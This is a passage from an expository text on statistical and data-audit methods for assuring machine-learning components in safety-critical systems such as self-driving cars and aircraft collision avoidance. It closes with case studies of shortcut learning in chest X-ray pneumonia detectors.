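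Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on programs failing independently, which testers can't confirm. If three separately written programs vote and each fails on one input in a million, the chance that two fail together is about 3 in a trillion if their failures are independent. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would, if independent, fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

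Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain part of the reason why programs don't fail independently, even when written by teams that never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two networks that detect pedestrians would presumably both struggle with a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road.

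They reached the same limit by another route. Bayesian statistics treats the failure rate as uncertain, starts from a prior (what the observer believed before the test) and updates it with the results. For an observer who starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t=t_0$, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure, and reaching the same confidence for a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure.

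Littlewood and Strigini do not think the requirements are unreasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that software does not need to be this reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure could support a claim of one failure in 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

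### What prior evidence can add

An observer who starts with some knowledge of the system needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that nearly all the confidence must then come from this prior belief. If the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the system meets the requirement. A developer's good record helps only a little. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the eleventh to succeed with probability $11/12$, or about 92%.

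A standard Bayesian calculation also needs a curve that gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so an assessor who picks a convenient curve adds assumptions that can determine the result when a test produces no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the curve that gives the least confidence among all those that fit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and a lowest rate $p_l$ that current technology could achieve. The aim is to support the claim that the rate is no higher than a less demanding bound $p$.

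For a test of $n$ miles without failure, the worst case is easy to find. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the poorest car that still meets the goal, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where a car that breaks the bound has the best chance of passing unnoticed. The assessor's confidence afterwards is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

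If $p$ is the human death rate from the RAND report and $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of it, reaching 95% takes these distances:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A justified prior confidence of 90% therefore cuts the test to a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. Testing for the billion-hour target would still be impractically long, at about 750 million hours without failure.

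A single death can also erase the gain. Suppose one occurs and the assessor has set $p_l$ at one death per $10^{15}$ miles, a figure Zhao and colleagues mention. In the worst case, the assessor's entire 90% prior probability that the car met its goal is now placed at that rate. A car that good would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is overwhelming evidence against the belief that the car met its goal. The assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles to recover 95% confidence, whereas RAND's classical method would need about 435 million.

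The result then depends on where $\theta$ comes from. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the learned parts correct. They suggest drawing confidence from simulation, the record of similar systems, and simpler safety subsystems. These subsystems might stop the car without using machine learning, and engineers can verify them in the ordinary way. They are the most convincing source of confidence, but only for the failures they can catch. If a subsystem relies on the same detector as the main system and that detector misses a pedestrian, proof that the subsystem stops the car correctly doesn't help.

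### Generalisation bounds

Many questions about a learned component don't involve such rare events. The developers of a pedestrian detector may want to know whether it misses 2% or 4% of pedestrians. For this they can use a generalisation bound, which limits how far a model's error rate on new data can be from its error rate on the data they have.

The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true error rate is $e$ and the rate measured on $n$ independent test images is $\hat e$, then

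$$P\big(|\hat e-e|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For a margin $t$ of 0.01 and a 5% chance of being wrong, the developers need

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400$$

images. The number of weights in the network does not matter, and neither does the way it was trained. A margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many images, about 1.8 million.

The guarantee applies to one model that the developers fixed before they looked at the test images. If they try several models on the same images and keep the best, some of that model's advantage may be luck. Covering $M$ models at once changes the 2 inside the logarithm to $2M$, so the number of images needed grows slowly, to about 41,500 for a hundred models and 87,500 for a million.

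A bound that held for every possible setting of the network's weights would be even more valuable, because the developers could then use the training set itself as evidence. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model does not apply to the training score, because the weights depend on the training images. A bound for every setting would still apply, since it would cover whichever weights training produced.

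A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the same formula requires about 111 billion images. With a more realistic 100,000 images, the margin is about 10.5. An error rate can't be more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

More refined theories measure how flexible a type of network is, instead of counting settings, but they have a similar problem. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned those labels almost perfectly but were no better than guessing on new pictures. A bound that covers all networks of that type has to cover these too, so it must allow for errors that large even when the training error is close to zero. Researchers have obtained tighter bounds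 by considering the particular network that training found, but these are usually still well above the error measured on held-out data.

EASA dealt with this question in a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) and its 2021 sequel made generalisation a central part of learning assurance. Both reviewed the theoretical bounds and recognised that those for deep networks are generally too loose to be useful with realistic amounts of data. Measuring a finished model on separate data remains the workable option, because 18,400 images are feasible to collect and the assessor needs to approve only one model.

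Even a tight bound on a model's error rate does not rule out that the model relies on a shortcut, such as identifying bears by the snow behind them. Two models with the same measured error may also behave differently in use, a condition known as underspecification.

### Scenes that nobody has logged

A log of past driving contains some information about how much is missing from it. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to extract it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a log holds $n$ scenes and $N_1$ of them are of types that occur exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene belongs to an unseen type is

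$$\hat P(\text{new})=\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by removing each scene from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the rest. It does not if the scene was the only one of its type, so the proportion of scenes whose type would have been new is $N_1/n$.

If 40 of 10,000 logged scenes are of types seen only once, the probability that the next scene is of a new type is about 0.4%. This estimate is rough, because chance alone could easily move the count of 40 by a dozen either way. It also doesn't measure how well the car handles scenes of a new type. If the car mishandled one in a hundred such scenes, they alone would cause failures in 4 of every 100,000 scenes.

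The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a type. If "pedestrian crossing at night" is one type, the log may contain hundreds of examples. If they split it by clothing, rain and street lighting, many of the new types will occur only once, and the estimate will rise even though the log has not changed. An assessor should therefore ask how the engineers defined a type before asking for the percentage.

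Engineers sometimes ask a different question, which is how long they must drive to meet every type at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of cards. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues brought it to driving tests in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019). For $k$ equally common types the expected number of scenes is

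$$k\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1k\right).$$

Driving scenes are not equally common, and this matters far more than the number of types. Here are three invented worlds with 1,000 types each:

| How common the types are | Expected scenes to see all | Scenes for a 95% chance of seeing all |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 7,500 | 9,900 |
| One type occurs once in a million scenes, the rest are common | 1 million | 3 million |
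| A hundred types each occur once in a million scenes, the rest are common | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

The rarest types determine the total, and the 3 million in the middle row is another instance of the rule of three. The calculation requires a complete list of types and the frequency of the rarest ones. Engineers who had both could stage the rare scenes on a test track instead of waiting for them. The Good-Turing estimate requires neither, so it is more useful for judging whether a log is nearly complete, though it doesn't identify which types are missing.

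Encountering or staging a type of scene once is also a weak test of it, because the tester has to assume that the car will handle similar scenes similarly. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify two such assumptions in common test methods. One is that a car which passes a difficult test will pass easier versions of it. The other is that a car which completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started from any intermediate point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not behave like this. A tester therefore cannot safely replace millions of ordinary miles with a short list of hard scenarios.

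### Independent tests, an unchanged world and an unchanged model

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, but successive camera frames are not. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records a crossing pedestrian in perhaps a hundred frames, and a detector that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers: the overall failure probability $x$, and the probability $\lambda$ that another failure follows a failure. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is

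$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\lambda=x$, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If failures are independent, a detector that fails on one frame in 1,000 has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 frames without a failure. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 74%. Testers would then need about 30,000 frames, instead of the 3,000 given by the rule of three, to reach the same conclusion.

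Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how much they doubt whether the tests are independent, then calculate the worst case. When the assessor has no doubt, the result is the ordinary Bayesian one. Otherwise the ordinary result can be extremely optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), confidence that relies on independence becomes more over-optimistic as the number of tests grows. For video, the practical remedy is to count encounters or journeys instead of frames, which gives a much smaller but more accurate sample size.

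The calculations also assume that conditions stay as they were during the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Learned models have the same problem, known as distribution shift. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

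The assumption that the model stays unchanged is the hardest for a manufacturer to accept. Suppose the detector misses a wheelchair user in the second year of the eight-year test. The manufacturer can either leave a known fault in a million cars or retrain the detector and no longer count the first two years in full. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in ordinary software there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seemed to be another long run without failure. There is even less reason to count earlier test hours after a network has been retrained.

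Zhao and colleagues propose a way to keep some of the old evidence after an update. An assessor states a belief about how the failure rates before and after the update are related, and that belief determines how much of the evidence carries over. They treat a move to another country in the same way. For small updates they consider a simpler argument, that the car's overall failure rate may stay constant because a conventional safety subsystem catches most of the detector's mistakes. They call this only a first approximation, since a retrained detector makes different mistakes and the subsystem may not catch the new ones.

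## Audits of the data: coverage, representativeness and gaps

Engineers need a list of what the data should contain to find the scenes that a driving log has missed, because a Good-Turing estimate doesn't identify them. They usually start from the ODD, then check whether the data set is complete and representative. A *complete* data set contains every relevant value of the ODD parameters and every relevant combination of values. In a *representative* data set, those values occur in the proportions that the system will meet in use.

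### From an operating domain to a checklist

For the pedestrian detector, an engineer might divide the light into five bins, from midday sun to dim street lamps, and the car's speed into five bins of 10 km/h each. Every image gets a label for light and speed, and a program counts the images in each bin. An empty bin, like the empty cell in a traceability table, shows something that the data should contain but don't. The engineer has to make the bins narrow enough to reveal such gaps. If one bin runs from dusk to midnight, sunset images alone can fill it, and the count won't show that night images are missing.

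Combinations are much harder to cover than single bins. Ten parameters with five values each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 27,000 hours to label one image of each combination. An eleventh parameter with five values would multiply the work by five.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values:

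$$\binom{10}{2}\times 5^2 = 45\times 25 = 1{,}125.$$

A single image covers 45 of these at once. At least 25 images are therefore necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three conditions. A pairwise set may show a dark coat at night, a dark coat in the rain and a rainy night in separate images, but never a person in a dark coat on a rainy night. The same ten parameters have 15,000 three-way combinations, and forty images can contain at most 4,800 of them. Pairwise coverage also ignores how many examples there are of each pair. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, point out that one data point is enough to satisfy it, even for a critical scenario.

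Pairwise coverage can help reveal hidden correlations if the auditor treats the label as one more parameter. In the pictures of bears and dogs, the pair "bear, no snow" would then have been an empty cell. But a single picture of a bear on grass would fill the cell and leave the correlation almost as strong. Representative data would also contain the correlation if the bears in the system's working environment mostly stand in snow.

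### Counting combinations in simulated aircraft encounters

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) attempted full coverage on a problem with few enough inputs to allow it. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), they audited data for VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They divided its five inputs into bins: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical rate of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60) and the previous advice (9). Their data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows.

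| Combinations under consideration | Number | Covered by the data |
|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | – |
| One bin each for the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advice | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| After removing encounters judged impossible or harmless | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction rests partly on physics. In these simulations the other aircraft flies level, so the altitude gap closes at 3,200 feet a minute at most. The researchers treat a gap of 100 feet as a near collision. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest gap worth testing is therefore

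$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min(1500,\;100+53.3\,\tau)\ \text{feet},$$

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With ten seconds left, the formula gives 633 feet.

They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which is harder to defend. If one aircraft is above the other and climbing away, the encounter is harmless unless the network wrongly advises a descent, which could create the conflict it was meant to prevent. Leaving such encounters out of the checklist means assuming that the network gives sensible advice in them. The first reduction has a similar weakness, because the previous advice is one of the network's inputs and could affect its new advice.

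The low coverage was to be expected, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. It shows that a dataset can have many rows and still leave most of the ODD uncovered. Nearly two million rows fell into only a few thousand combinations, because successive moments of one flight are much alike. The audit's most useful product is the list of the 74,415 missing combinations, each of which an engineer can turn into a new simulation. Developers of a pedestrian detector would find such gaps harder to fill, because they would have to find or stage the missing scenes on real streets.

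Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single row falls into it. They acknowledge that this shows only that someone ran the system on that combination, not whether it gave the right advice.

### Measuring proportions

In August 2026 the group published a companion study on representativeness, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They again used 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters, and added a second system that advises pilots to turn. They wanted a method that would satisfy EASA's learning-assurance guidance, which calls for data sampled according to a prescribed distribution and lists the chi-squared test as one way to check this. They read the guidance as anticipating pairwise coverage for completeness.

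An engineer using their method first chooses a target distribution for each parameter. Real operational data is the preferred source, followed by reference simulations, physical reasoning and expert judgement. The engineer then compares the target with the data, bin by bin. Let $P_i$ be the share of rows that should fall in bin $i$ and $Q_i$ the share that does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

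$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the shares agree, and it grows fastest where $P_i$ is large and $Q_i$ is small. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. Five empty bins that should each hold 1% of the data then add about 0.46 to the divergence, but would add 0.81 if the substitute were one in a billion.

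Cramér's $V$ comes from the chi-squared statistic. For $n$ rows,

$$\chi^2=n\sum_i\frac{(Q_i-P_i)^2}{P_i},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that half of a detector's images should show night scenes, but only 10% do. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.51 and $V$ is 0.8. The researchers count a divergence of 0.5 or more, or a $V$ of 0.4 or more, as a failure, so this collection would fail on both measures.

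The chi-squared test failed because of the factor $n$. Suppose instead that 49.8% of the images show night, a trivial difference. With 1,000 images, $\chi^2$ is 0.016, below the limit of 3.84 at which the test rejects the data. With 1.97 million images and the same percentages, it is 31.5, and the test rejects them. The test measures how sure one can be that *some* difference exists, and with enough rows one can be sure of even a trivial one. It also assumes that rows are independent, but successive moments of a flight are not. Stefani and colleagues found that it rejected even the time to closest approach, whose distribution was almost perfectly flat, as intended. They kept $V$, which removes the effect of $n$, and used it alongside the divergence.

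These are some of their results:

| Parameter | Range spanned | Bins filled | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Relative altitude | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Own vertical rate | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |

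A range above 100% means that the simulations ran past the limits of the ODD, and the researchers assessed only the part inside.

Most of the rows for relative altitude lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target was a broad bell curve extending 2,800 feet above and below it. A coverage report would still look reassuring, because the data spanned almost the whole range and filled nine in ten bins. The researchers attribute the conflicting ratings to the empty bins, because the divergence is very sensitive to them.

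There may be a simpler explanation, because the published values of $V$ do not fit the published formula. For the time to closest approach, $\chi^2=nV^2$ would be at most $1{,}970{,}000\times 0.0013^2\approx 3.3$. With 100 bins the test rejects only above about 123, so this parameter should have passed easily, but the researchers report that it failed at every number of bins they tried. They probably also divided by the number of bins minus one when calculating $V$, since they mention adjusting for the degrees of freedom. If so, relative altitude would have a $V$ of about 1.7 under the printed formula and would fail on both measures. It fails anyway under the researchers' own rule, which requires every bin to contain data before either measure counts.

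The fail does not establish that the altitude data is unrepresentative, because the researchers had no operational records to compare it with and assumed the target. They concede that real encounters cluster near small altitude differences, so the fail partly reflects an unrealistic bell curve. The thresholds are also rules of thumb. Those for $V$ come from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences, and nobody has tied them to the harm that a gap could cause. As in the completeness study, the simulations also served another purpose, so the ratings are a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of a finished product.

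The method also checks each parameter separately. A set of street images could have the right share of night images and the right share of rain images but none taken on a rainy night. Checking combinations as well would catch that gap, but it wouldn't establish how often each combination should occur.

### ForMuLA and MLEAP

EASA had already sponsored two attempts at such audits. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration between EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, mainly investigated mathematical proof techniques for learned systems, using the example of a model that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment. As Stefani and colleagues recount, the project compared the durations of flight phases with bell curves prescribed in the ODD, mostly using the chi-squared test. The project team reported that the test could reject data that appeared to match the target by eye, and that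 changing the significance level could reverse the result. Small or empty bins and a limited data set made the test even less reliable, whereas at DLR the test had caused trouble because there was too much data.

To check whether the data were complete, the ForMuLA team tabulated mission patterns against operating environments and inspected the table visually. Stefani and colleagues object that the team did not specify how finely the table was divided and computed no score. Visual inspection is sensible when there are only two dimensions, but it is not possible with ten.

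In the broader MLEAP project, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. They used air-traffic speech, photographs of aircraft damage and data from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but found no method that isolated even a few of them. According to the final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, though they helped to structure an assessment. The methods produced results for tables and images, but no helpful ones for speech.

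The consortium also argues that better tools won't remove the difficulty, because measuring completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data is supposed to represent. DLR's bell curve was a guess at that extent and distribution.

Its report also describes a trade-off between the two properties. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair. A representative collection of 100,000 pedestrians would contain about ten wheelchair users, too few to train a detector or measure its error rate. If the developers add a thousand more, the collection covers wheelchair users properly but is no longer representative. In testing, they can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately for each group and weighting it by how common the group is. But they then need another source for how common wheelchair users are on the streets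 where the car will drive, because they can no longer get that figure from the collection.

### Deriving the operating domain from data

All of these audits compare data with an ODD that experts wrote. In January 2026, four of the five DLR researchers behind the collision-avoidance audits proposed working in the opposite direction. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with recorded operating states and treat each one as evidence that similar states belong to the domain. Around every recorded state $i$ they place a smooth hill, $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the hills into

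$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and count a new state $x$ as inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold with recorded states they have held back, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share, such as 10%.

The method is useful because it captures relationships between parameters that experts find hard to write down, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. It also follows the shape of the data fairly closely. The team withheld one region of the vertical collision-avoidance data, then tested points from that region. The simplest alternative, a convex surface stretched around all the remaining points, wrongly included 54.7% of them. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once the team had marked the region as outside.

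Christensen and colleagues then compared the derived domains with the known ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. With the threshold set for 10%, however, the method identified only 59% of the points in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

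For an auditor, that shortfall is more useful than the derived domain because it marks conditions that the experts included but the data doesn't support. Replacing the experts' ODD with the derived one would defeat the purpose of the audit, since data will look complete when compared with a domain drawn around it. Christensen and colleagues say that their method finds where data is dense, not where operation is safe. The derived domain therefore includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and omits safe ones that weren't. They offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

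### Parameters that nobody named

The main objection to auditing data is that the auditor can count only what somebody has listed. Sahu and Carlan, for example, trained a network to mark railway tracks in pictures from RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams, and measured pairwise coverage of the labels they had chosen for the ODD. The images covered 712 of the 714 pairs, or 99.7%.

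The weather labels were limited to sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage score did not show how the network would perform in fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the 1,000 test images, the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. In a similar experiment with stop signs, artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.33% to 32.6%. Some of the loss may come from the artificial look of the weather, so neither figure is a prediction of performance in real fog or snow.

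A program that groups the data without a predefined list of conditions can partly address this problem, depending on what it groups. Stefani and colleagues discuss a method by Weissensteiner and colleagues that clusters driving scenarios by parameters engineers have already named. It reduces the number of scenarios to test, but it cannot discover a condition missing from those parameters, such as fog. Clustering images by the features that a network computes from them is more promising. For example, it might reveal a small group of pictures taken in tunnels, which an engineer could recognise and add to the list. It cannot find a condition that is absent from the collection, and it may miss one that is present because a network can represent quite different scenes in nearly the same way.

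Novelty search looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Sahu and Carlan describe a measure called surprise adequacy, which scores a new input by how unusual the network's response to it is. Applied to fresh recordings, it could pick out the first images taken in fog, provided that fog changes the features the network has learned to compute. Other methods generate unusual inputs. Sahu and Carlan altered traffic-sign images to trigger patterns of network activity that their test set had not produced, and the network then missed 98.33% of the stop signs. This result is hard to interpret because someone still has to establish whether a camera would ever record images like these.

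An auditor can also check coverage in reverse, by measuring how much of the data the list describes. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, converted driving records from Boston and Singapore into more than 250,000 scenes, each a network of lanes, crossings and road users. They searched the scenes for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing, and labelled any scene that matched none of them "unknown". A large share of unknown scenes would show that the list is too short, but a small share would not prove that it is complete, because a scene with a fallen tree on a straight road still matches "straight road".

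They also scored how well the training data prepares a vehicle for a scene:

$$\text{competence}=\frac{\min(n,c)}{n}\times(1-\text{complexity}),$$

where $c$ is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns, $n$ is the number judged sufficient, and complexity runs from 0 to 1. If 1,000 examples are sufficient and the data has 250, a scene of complexity 0.4 scores 0.15. The count is generous, however. The records contain a scene every half second, so waiting behind one bus for thirty seconds produces sixty examples.

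None of these methods can identify a condition that appears in no recording and that no program generates, but people sometimes can. Sahu and Carlan describe CV-HAZOP, a review procedure in which experts go through every part of a vision system and combine its parameters with guide words. For instance, combining "light source intensity" with "more" leads them to consider the overexposure of lit objects. A reviewer who applied "less" to the clarity of the air would soon think of fog, without needing a picture of it. The procedure doesn't show how common a hazard is or whether the network copes with it, and reviewers can still overlook hazards.

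Adding a newly identified condition, such as fog, to a pairwise checklist takes little work. If the checklist already has ten parameters with five values each, an eleventh adds 250 pairs, for a total of 1,375, whereas testing every full combination would add 39 million cases. Most of the work is going back through the existing images to label each one for fog.

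## Experiments on hidden correlations

An audit of the data can show whether bears and snow ever appear separately, but not which of the two a trained network responds to. Testing that requires changing the data or the picture and seeing how the network's answers change. In 2016, Koopman and Wagner listed accidental correlations in training data among the likely causes of brittle behaviour, but gave no measurements. Measurements from chest X-rays followed two years later.

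### How a shortcut earns a high score

During training, a network's error falls whenever the network learns to detect a feature that correlates with the label. The training program has no information about why the two are correlated. Suppose one hospital treats many pneumonia patients and its technicians place a metal token in the corner of every X-ray. Detecting the token then lowers the error, as detecting an infected lung does, and the token may be easier to detect.

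Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each. Pneumonia affects 30% of the patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B, and only A's images contain a token. A model that responds only to the token gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score.

Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two hospitals have 310 sick patients and 1,690 healthy ones, which makes 523,900 pairs:

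| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 297,000 | Sick patient |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 9,900 | Tie |
| B | A | 7,000 | Healthy patient |

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{297{,}000+\tfrac12\,(210{,}000+9{,}900)}{523{,}900}\approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and its AUC is 0.50. Its AUC still looks respectable when the two hospitals' data are pooled.

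As with the bears in snow, a held-out test would not expose the shortcut. A random fifth of the images, held out for testing, would have the same tokens and disease rates as the rest, so the model would score about 0.78 again.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, came across almost exactly this situation. They had 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then tested each version on patients it had not seen. These are the AUCs:

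| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals, about the same as each hospital's own network scored on its own patients. Training on both therefore did little to help the network find pneumonia among patients of one hospital. It helped mainly with pairs of patients from different hospitals, where the hospital alone is often enough to rank them. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone. It scored 0.861, higher than the 0.78 above, mostly because NIH supplied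 nearly three quarters of the test images, so more of the healthy patients came from the hospital with the low pneumonia rate.

The score of 0.815 in Indiana was the best of the three there, although the fall from 0.931 looks like a failure to generalise. The ranking of the three is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The comparison shows that the pooled score was inflated, but not that pooling the data made the network worse.

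Real hospitals also differ in age, severity and labelling. To isolate the disease rate, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
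| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. With unequal rates, its home score rose whichever hospital had the higher rate, and statistical tests easily rule out chance. This is the study's strongest evidence that the networks relied on the hospital. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the middle and bottom rows overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

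The hospital was also easy to detect. A network trained to identify an image's source was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens helped, but painting over them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 patches each, an average of 36 patches per image were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

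Using a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network identified without error whether each of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency room. The pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41.1% and 32.8%. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency room's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

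### COVID-19 detectors built from separate archives

In 2020 many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. In the two-hospital example this corresponds to disease rates of 100% and 0%, and a model that detects only the token would score a perfect 1.

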